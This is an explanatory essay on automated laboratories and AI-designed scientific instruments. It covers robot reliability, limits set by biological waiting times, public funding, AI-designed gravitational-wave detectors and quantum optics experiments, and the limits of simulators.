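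Even rare failures add up over a long experiment. QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, used Anthropic's standard to develop a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. If every step of an experiment were that reliable and failures were independent, a 100-step experiment would finish without help only about half the time (0.993¹⁰⁰ is 0.50). At 99.99% per step, it would do so 99% of the time. To run overnight, a laboratory therefore needs very reliable steps or robots that can recover from their own mistakes.

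Samples can also behave in ways the software doesn't account for. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs until researchers explained that the problem was physical. In Ginkgo's first round, copies of the same recipe often gave very different readings. GPT-5 pointed this out, but Ginkgo's staff had to test the stock solutions by hand. They diluted some so the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids forming.

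Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the main experiment had fundamental flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left nothing but two sugars in every well, and the other had too much liquid. But Ginkgo had limited the scope for such mistakes, because its staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the materials, and loaded and unloaded the machines.

Some of the targets A-Lab failed to make required techniques that it had but couldn't use flexibly. Of the 17 targets it failed to make in 2023, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. A chemist would grind the product again and reheat it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the software couldn't add those steps. People who did this by hand made two more of the targets, including the disputed Mg₃NiO₄.

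### Waiting for cells and animals

Robots save the most time on repetition and on searches through known variables. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *First-ever autonomous material synthesis by pulsed laser deposition* reports that automation made exploring growth conditions for ultrathin films of tungsten diselenide 10 to 100 times faster. North Carolina State University's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes the university's automated laboratory, which searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions for better ways to make industrial chemicals.

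Robots can't make cells grow or animals age faster. In Ginkgo's laboratory, GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse a batch of results and propose new experiments, while the plates usually had to stand for 20 hours. A model that did this instantly would have shortened the cycle by only about 5%. More robots could test more recipes in each cycle but wouldn't shorten it.

This matters most when each experiment depends on the last. Five rounds of 20 hours take a little over four days, but five rounds with mice that have to reach 18 months of age take seven and a half years, however many cages the laboratory has. Using a robot to feed the mice does not shorten these rounds, but a good hypothesis that removes one of them saves 18 months.

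The 36-month project used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law had 30 months of testing. If robots made all the testing 100 times faster, the project would take just over six months. If half the testing time was spent waiting for cells to grow, which robots can't speed up, the project would take about 21 months. That would still save about 15 months, compared with two months from generating hypotheses instantly. Automation is therefore a good answer to the complaint that testing is slow, at least in fields where most of the delay comes from handling samples.

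Biomedicine has benefited less so far. Zitnik writes that the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal" there. Protein synthesis suited automation unusually well because a machine could read the result, a green glow, the next day. Many questions in biology have no such measurement, and some have none at all, so an automated loop can't search for their answers.

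### What public money should buy

Governments have started to pay for automated laboratories, and Google DeepMind's July essay lists several programmes. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of facilities. The Genesis Mission, a US government programme, will connect the Department of Energy's national laboratories with universities and AI companies. The UK has issued a call for ideas on automated laboratories and already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. Scientific American reports that the Department of Energy is also funding a 97-robot laboratory in Washington State, which Ginkgo will build and should open by 2030.

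The National Science Foundation's money would pay for 50 laboratories at A-Lab's price of $2 million each, with nothing left for staff, repairs or materials. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* notes that when robots run thousands of reactions in the time a team might run dozens, reagent cost becomes the limiting factor.

Google DeepMind recommends that governments share automated laboratories among many researchers, as they already do with large facilities such as X-ray sources. Sharing would help small universities that couldn't afford their own laboratories, and it would keep the machines busy, though heavy use can cause delays. When demand at Ginkgo's laboratory was high, some of the 20-hour incubations stretched to 30 hours. Researchers could also use commercial services, such as the one Ginkgo launched in March 2026, with prices starting at $39 per run. A funder could pay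 for access to such services before it commits to a building, and would learn which experiments researchers want.

The main argument for funding more runs of known techniques is that the benefit is fairly predictable. Laboratories already know how to test many hypotheses that remain untested, and a shared facility can serve several fields at once. Robots also record failed experiments as routinely as successful ones. If funders required laboratories to publish these records in a standard form, the records could be collected in archives like the Protein Data Bank, and language models could learn from the failures as well.

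Investing in new techniques is riskier because they can't be bought ready-made, and a project to develop one may produce nothing. But a successful technique can answer questions that no number of existing tests would settle. Improving a measurement can also help more than running it faster, as in Scannell and Bosley's model of drug screening, and it doesn't require extra samples.

A funder can often decide whether to fund more runs or a better measurement by asking applicants which result from an existing instrument would change their minds. If they can name one, they need more runs. If every result they can obtain would be about equally likely whether or not they were right, more runs will not help, and the money should go towards a better measurement.

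The choice is less stark if automated laboratories can add instruments later. Each of Ginkgo's carts holds a single instrument, and the company can rearrange the carts. A new technique could therefore reach many users soon after someone makes it reliable enough for a robot. Public laboratories should be built the same way, because a facility that opens in 2030 with a fixed set of instruments would limit its users to measurements chosen years earlier.

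Funders should set aside part of each automation budget for checking results with a second, independent method. A-Lab could make hundreds of samples in a few weeks, but a few extra measurements and an experienced crystallographer might have prevented most of the dispute over what the samples were.

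## Whether AI can help invent new instruments and methods

Someone has to invent a measurement before an automated laboratory can repeat it thousands of times. If technique is the bottleneck in the natural sciences, a model that designs a better instrument could do more good than one that proposes more hypotheses. King expects AI scientists will eventually have to design and commission new instruments themselves.

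AI can extend what scientists observe by designing hardware, extracting more information from signals that instruments already record, or designing molecules that serve as tools. Hardware design has advanced most in optics, where physicists can often simulate an instrument accurately before they build it. *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (2026), a review in *Nature*, describes a recent move from tuning a few parameters to proposing entirely new layouts.

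### An experiment designed overnight

In 2014 Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student at the University of Vienna, was looking for a way to observe a particular quantum state of light. He and his fellow students spent months at a blackboard without finding one. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* reports that he wrote a program called Melvin and left it running on the problem overnight. Melvin assembled virtual experiments from ordinary laboratory parts, calculated what each would produce, and reused useful combinations in later attempts.

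By morning it had a design. Krenn's supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, liked it and pointed out that the layout was asymmetric even though the state was symmetric, which may be why nobody had thought of it.

Krenn also describes a more surprising result in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). He had given Melvin two crystals that each turn laser light into pairs of photons, and it used them in a way he hadn't considered. If photons from both crystals travel along the same paths, nobody can tell which crystal produced a given pair. If the first crystal makes pairs in state 00 and the second makes pairs in state 11, the pair is then in a combination of both states. Its photons are therefore entangled, meaning that neither can be fully described on its own. Krenn and his colleagues named the technique entanglement by path identity. Physicists had demonstrated the underlying effect in the early 1990s but had not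 developed it into a general way of making complex entangled states.

These cases give some support to Amodei's view that a shortage of ingenuity holds back new techniques. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment with Krenn, thought the group could have found Melvin's first design without help, but conceded that it hadn't. But getting the experiment to work then took another four years. When a program can produce a design in a night, nearly all the remaining delay is in the laboratory.

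### How an optimiser improves a design

Krenn's later programs combine a simulator, which predicts what a set-up will do, with an optimiser, which changes the set-up to improve the prediction. A beam splitter, a mirror that reflects some light and lets the rest through, is a simple example. If one photon enters from each side, the chance that they leave by different exits is

chance = (2T − 1)²

where T is the share of light that the mirror transmits. Suppose a physicist wants the photons always to leave together, and starts with a T of 0.75. The chance that they separate is then 0.25. The slope of the formula is 4(2T − 1), or 2 at this point, so lowering T should help. If the optimiser changes T by a tenth of the slope at each step, T falls to 0.55 and then to 0.51, and the chance falls to 0.01 and then to 0.0004. The program is approaching an evenly balanced beam splitter, which physicists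 have used for this purpose since the 1980s.

An optimiser adjusting hundreds of parameters needs the slope for each one. *esQueranto* (Armezzani, Jaouni et al., 2026) describes a simulator for quantum optics that calculates these slopes automatically. The optimiser can use slopes to set how reflective a mirror should be, but not to decide whether to put a mirror there. With ten mirrors and beam splitters, more than 100 million layouts are possible, too many to optimise one by one.

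*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) gets around this with a template that contains many layouts. The template is a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. The optimiser can effectively remove a mirror by raising its transmission to the maximum, so that all the light passes through. It can therefore choose a layout by setting numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of them, including laser powers, mirror masses and distances.

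### New layouts for gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time from events such as the merger of two black holes. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects them by sending laser light along two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which slightly alters how the two beams combine.

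Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, a physicist who had helped optimise LIGO, searched their template with a program called Urania. It ran 1,000 optimisations in parallel, returned more often to the best designs, and removed parts that made no difference. The designs had to stay within realistic limits, such as arms no longer than four kilometres. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor.

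More than 50 designs beat Voyager, a detector that LIGO's physicists have planned but not built. To make the comparison fair, the team first used an optimiser to tune Voyager's existing layout for each range of frequencies. For each range, the table gives the largest improvement in sensitivity at any single frequency.

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Gain over Voyager after tuning | Gain over Voyager as planned |
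|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 | 9.0 |

Much of the low-frequency gain seems to come from tuning a layout people had already invented. The peak figures also exaggerate the new designs' overall advantage. Across the whole supernova range, the best design was on average only 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. The design for neutron-star mergers averaged 4.1 times, which would be a huge improvement, because a detector that much more sensitive can observe events 4.1 times as far away and so covers 4.1³, or about 69, times the volume of space.

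The comparisons leave out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in the mirrors' coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated it for the simplified versions of three designs, it was too high in the designs with short cavities between very light mirrors. They searched again with the minimum length raised from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which lowered the noise. The general-purpose design would still need better coatings to reach its full gain at low frequencies. Simplifying the neutron-star design to make it more practical had also halved its sensitivity.

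Adhikari gave a lower estimate in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. He said LIGO would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known about one of the program's tricks, a three-kilometre ring in which the light circulates before it reaches the detector. By the same cubic rule, LIGO would have observed a third to a half more events.

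The team took months to understand why the ring worked. It probably relies on ideas for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but that nobody had tried in an experiment. As with path identity, people had overlooked a use for known physics. Thousands of physicists had thought about LIGO for some 40 years, so the program's success is good evidence that even experts leave useful designs unexplored.

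### What people have built

Nobody has built any of the AI-designed gravitational wave detectors. According to *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, a few of the designs could be used to upgrade existing observatories if tests succeed. Most would fit into LIGO's existing buildings and vacuum tubes, but some use two lasers that have to stay exactly synchronized, which may be hard with current technology.

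Researchers have built smaller experiments designed by software. In 2021 Krenn's group began designing experiments with PyTheus, a program that represents an optical set-up as a network of points and lines. It starts with every possible connection and adjusts the strength of each until the simulated output matches the desired state. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used it to look for the best way to entangle two particles that had never interacted. The resulting design was simpler than the method Zeilinger had proposed in 1993, and so unfamiliar that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. In December 2024 Xiao-Song Ma's group at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

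AI has also improved LIGO itself, through the control of its mirrors rather than their layout. The system that steadies the mirrors adds noise of its own. In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues trained a controller that adds less. In tests on the detector in Louisiana, it reduced the control noise between 10 and 30 Hz more than thirtyfold. Other noise remains, so the whole detector did not become thirty times as sensitive. *AI and the Research-Education Environment of Physics* (2026) argues that AI is still not quite providing concrete engineering upgrades to vital physics experiments. The new controller is a partial exception, but no major observatory yet uses a layout invented by AI.

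### Language models that write families of designs

PyTheus has to run a new search for each quantum state, and the computation required rises steeply with the number of photons. Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, trained a model to write short Python programs that each cover a whole family of states. One family begins with the four-photon state 0000 + 1111, in which all the photons are 0 or all are 1, and continues the same pattern with six photons, eight and so on. A correct program takes only the size as input and generates the set-up for that member of the family.

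Calculating the state a set-up produces is routine, but finding a set-up that produces a given state is hard. The researchers therefore generated 56 million random programs, calculated the first three states each would produce, and trained the model to recover the program from the states. They then gave it the first three states of 20 families that interest physicists and tested whether its programs also worked for larger sizes.

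The model solved six of the 20 families of states, including two for which nobody had known a general design. For six more, its best program reproduced the three given states but failed on larger ones. For the other eight, it failed to reproduce the given states. A general design also helps physicists understand the solution, because they can read the program and see which group of parts repeats as the set-up grows.

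This was a small model, with 133 million parameters, that was not trained on physics papers and couldn't discuss them. By contrast, *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents with access to intelligent tools* (2025) describes agents built on general-purpose language models. They take ideas from the literature, turn each into a precise specification and pass it to PyTheus, which searches for an experimental set-up that meets it. Two of the ideas led to follow-up papers.

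*GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes a similar agent for particle physics that proposes changes to a detector's shape and materials, then tests them in quick approximate simulations before detailed ones. When given descriptions of historical experiments, the agent proposed changes that matched known priorities for upgrades. This is encouraging, but the language model's training data may have included information about those upgrades.

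### More information from the same signal

Software can also reveal more without changing the instrument. The Analytical Scientist's *More than Meets the AI* mentions a portable scanner that records images while moving quickly and uses AI to correct the blur. DNA sequencing is a case with good measurements.

One type of sequencing machine joins a piece of DNA into a loop, and an enzyme copies the loop many times. Each letter gives off a flash of coloured light as the enzyme adds it. A single pass gets roughly one letter in ten wrong, so software compares the passes to work out the true sequence, a step in what biologists call base calling. If the mistakes were independent, a majority vote over nine passes would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But some mistakes recur across passes, for example when the software miscounts a long run of the same letter.

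In 2022 researchers at Google and their collaborators described DeepConsensus, a neural network that analyzes all the passes together, along with the length of each flash and the gaps between flashes. They trained it on DNA whose sequence was already known, so it could learn which patterns of flashes lead to mistakes. It made 42% fewer errors than the standard software on data from the same machine. It also produced 90% more reads with an expected error rate of at most one letter in 10,000.

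This works only if the data contain information that the older software did not use. DeepConsensus succeeded because the flashes contained such information about the sequence, but no software could find the yeast strain's altered letter in its growth curves.

A trained network can also add details that are not in the signal. If it has learned that a certain pattern nearly always occurs in DNA, it may misread a rare sequence that breaks the pattern as one that fits. Cryo-electron microscopists face the same danger when they align noisy images with a reference. A laboratory should therefore test such software on samples it has measured in another way, including unusual ones, because the network is most likely to be wrong about rare cases.

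### Molecules as tools

Many of biology's most useful tools are molecules. A protein that glows when it binds calcium lets researchers film nerve cell activity under a microscope, and Cas9, the enzyme in the best-known form of CRISPR, cuts DNA at a place specified by a strand of RNA. Nature's *CRISPR gets a power boost from AI-designed ‘molecular scissors’* (2026) reports that researchers have used AI to design working CRISPR enzymes not found in nature.

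An earlier example is OpenCRISPR-1, a gene-editing protein from the company Profluent. Its researchers trained a language model on protein sequences instead of text, including those of more than a million CRISPR systems from microbes. The model generated new sequences, and the researchers tested the most promising ones in human cells. OpenCRISPR-1 differs from standard Cas9 by about 400 amino acids. In the company's comparison, it edited a median of 55.7% of the DNA copies at the intended sites, compared with 48.3% for standard Cas9. At unintended sites, it edited 0.32%, compared with 6.1% for standard Cas9.

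Fewer unintended cuts would make experiments easier to interpret and treatments safer. But OpenCRISPR-1 does the same job as Cas9, and researchers found it by learning from natural enzymes. A designed sensor for a chemical that nobody can currently follow in a living cell would be much closer to a new way of observing.

Designing such a sensor is harder to automate than arranging mirrors, because no simulator can reliably predict how a new protein will behave in a cell. The computer scientist Jennifer Listgarten points out that few fields have an archive of measurements like the one used to train AlphaFold. Biologists have often taken tools from nature instead of designing them, including CRISPR and the light-sensitive proteins used in optogenetics. AI could help by searching genomes for unusual features, as Anthropic's agents did when they found ART, although nobody yet knows whether ART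 will become a tool.

### When the simulator is wrong or incomplete

Krenn and colleagues say that designing hardware this way requires a very large space of possible designs, a clear measure of success, and a reliable, reasonably fast simulator. The reliable simulator is the hardest to get. An optimiser picks the design with the highest predicted performance from a vast number, so it tends to favour designs that the simulator overrates. When the researchers checked sensitivity at too few frequencies, Urania produced designs that scored well but would have been useless, because they had very narrow peaks in sensitivity at exactly those frequencies.

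Even a correct simulation may assume perfect parts. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) notes that a gravitational-wave detector must tolerate manufacturing errors. To check this, engineers have to simulate a design many times with slightly different parts, which multiplies the computing time. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, reduce the computing time by training a neural network to imitate the slow simulator. The network only approximates the simulator, which itself approximates a real detector, so they still need the full simulator to check the network's best designs.

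The simulator also limits what a search can find. Armezzani and colleagues compare ten simulators for optics, and none covers all the effects on their list. Only their own, esQueranto, follows both individual photons and the changing shape of a beam. They imagine a sensor in which atoms alter the shape of a quantum beam, and the new shape carries the signal. A search could find this sensor only if the simulator modeled the atoms and the beam together. The group's long-term aim is a universal simulator.

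Even that would contain only known physics, and King warns that simulation cannot reveal phenomena absent from the model. Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, written by a philosopher of science, argues more broadly that people have to tell an AI model what the world is like. A simulator of all the optics known in 1894 would not have included X-rays, which Röntgen discovered the following year, so no optimiser could have used it to design an X-ray machine.

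A simulator limited to known effects could still help invent some new techniques. Ruska built the electron microscope using known facts about electrons and magnetic coils, and PCR uses an enzyme and a heating cycle that chemists understood well. A good enough simulator could have modeled both. How much AI can contribute therefore depends on how many future techniques will combine known effects and how many will need undiscovered ones.

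### Building an instrument and trusting it

A design is also far from a working instrument. Construction of LIGO began in 1994, and its first detection came in 2015. Language models can help with some of the engineering. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) presents six case studies, including device design and hardware control, but a human researcher directs the agents throughout. The gap is smaller in some fields. According to *When AI meets quantum information* (2026), superconducting circuits usually behave fairly closely to their designs once built, so they suit this approach well.

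Much of the remaining work is finding out why a new instrument misbehaves. Pinkard and Norlin argue in *The missing data for intelligent scientific instruments* that AI could learn this skill from records of experts' commands and the instruments' responses, but that most instruments discard these records. Saving them would be cheap compared with building new instruments. However, a model would learn most about existing kinds of equipment from them, and a new kind of instrument may fail in ways that no record includes.

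Users of a new instrument have to learn when to trust it. King distinguishes calibration, which adjusts a model to match known measurements, from validation, which tests it on measurements that weren't used in the adjustment. A flexible model can match the known measurements and still fail on the others. Validating a new mode of observation is especially hard because no older instrument can measure the same thing, so scientists usually start with cases they can check in some other way. AI can suggest useful checks, but someone still has to make the measurements.

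### Wagen's case for specialised tools

Corin Wagen (2026) argues in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* that agents will keep using specialised scientific tools indefinitely. Some people instead expect powerful models to make existing simulators unnecessary, either by writing their own or by reasoning directly from first principles. Wagen develops simulation software for chemistry and acknowledges that this biases him.

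Wagen first argues that a good tool stores expertise. To simulate a drug molecule attached to a protein, an agent has to decide how to add missing hydrogen atoms, which approximation of the forces to use, and how long to run the simulation. A capable model can work all this out, but doing so every time wastes effort and makes a long project more likely to fail. Programming agents similarly use existing version-control software instead of inventing their own.

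Tools can also check a model's reasoning. Language models work mainly with text and can be poor at judging three-dimensional shapes. An agent may strongly predict that a molecule fits into a pocket in a protein, and a program that tries to place it there can show that it is too big. The same program is bad at predicting how tightly the molecule will bind, so the agent has to distinguish the program's reliable results from its unreliable ones.

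Wagen's other reasons are cost and oversight. Predicting a molecule's properties with a small program costs far less than using a large language model, just as multiplying with a calculator is better than doing it in your head. Supervisors can also see what an agent did from the list of programs it ran, in terms they already understand.

The work on quantum optics supports him, since the language model there wrote specifications and left the search to PyTheus. But his reasons explain why agents should use tools more than they explain who will write those tools. An agent could write a simulator once, test it and reuse it with the same benefits. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl discuss how AI is starting to change the way researchers build such models. If agents become good at this, they could search for instruments in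 fields that have no simulator today, though they would still need measurements to check their simulators.

### What an AI-invented mode of observation would look like

To have invented a new instrument or method of observation, an AI would have to supply the central idea, not just better settings for an idea that people gave it. Someone would also have to get the instrument or method working, and an independent laboratory would have to confirm that it measures something nothing else could.

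No example described so far meets all of these conditions. The Nanjing experiment successfully used a layout that a program proposed, but it produces entanglement that physicists could already make in another way. Path identity is a new technique, but it is a way of making quantum states and did not by itself make a new class of things measurable. DeepConsensus and OpenCRISPR-1 make existing techniques more accurate. The proposed detectors could come closest, because they might pick up gravitational waves from the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, which nobody has done. Even then, some physicists would call them better gravitational-wave detectors, not a new way of observing.

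It would also be difficult to decide how much of the idea came from the AI. Krenn and colleagues chose the parts, the template and the goal, and Urania found the arrangement. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes a similar disagreement over whether AI is a discoverer or a tool like a microscope. For a laboratory that wants to see something new, credit matters much less than whether the design works.

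Without waiting decades for a new observatory, researchers could build small versions of several proposed layouts, chosen in advance, and report how many performed as predicted. They could also train a language model only on texts from before 1930 and ask it how to see objects too small for a light microscope. If it proposed focusing electrons with magnetic coils, that would be strong evidence that a model can invent a way of observing from existing knowledge.
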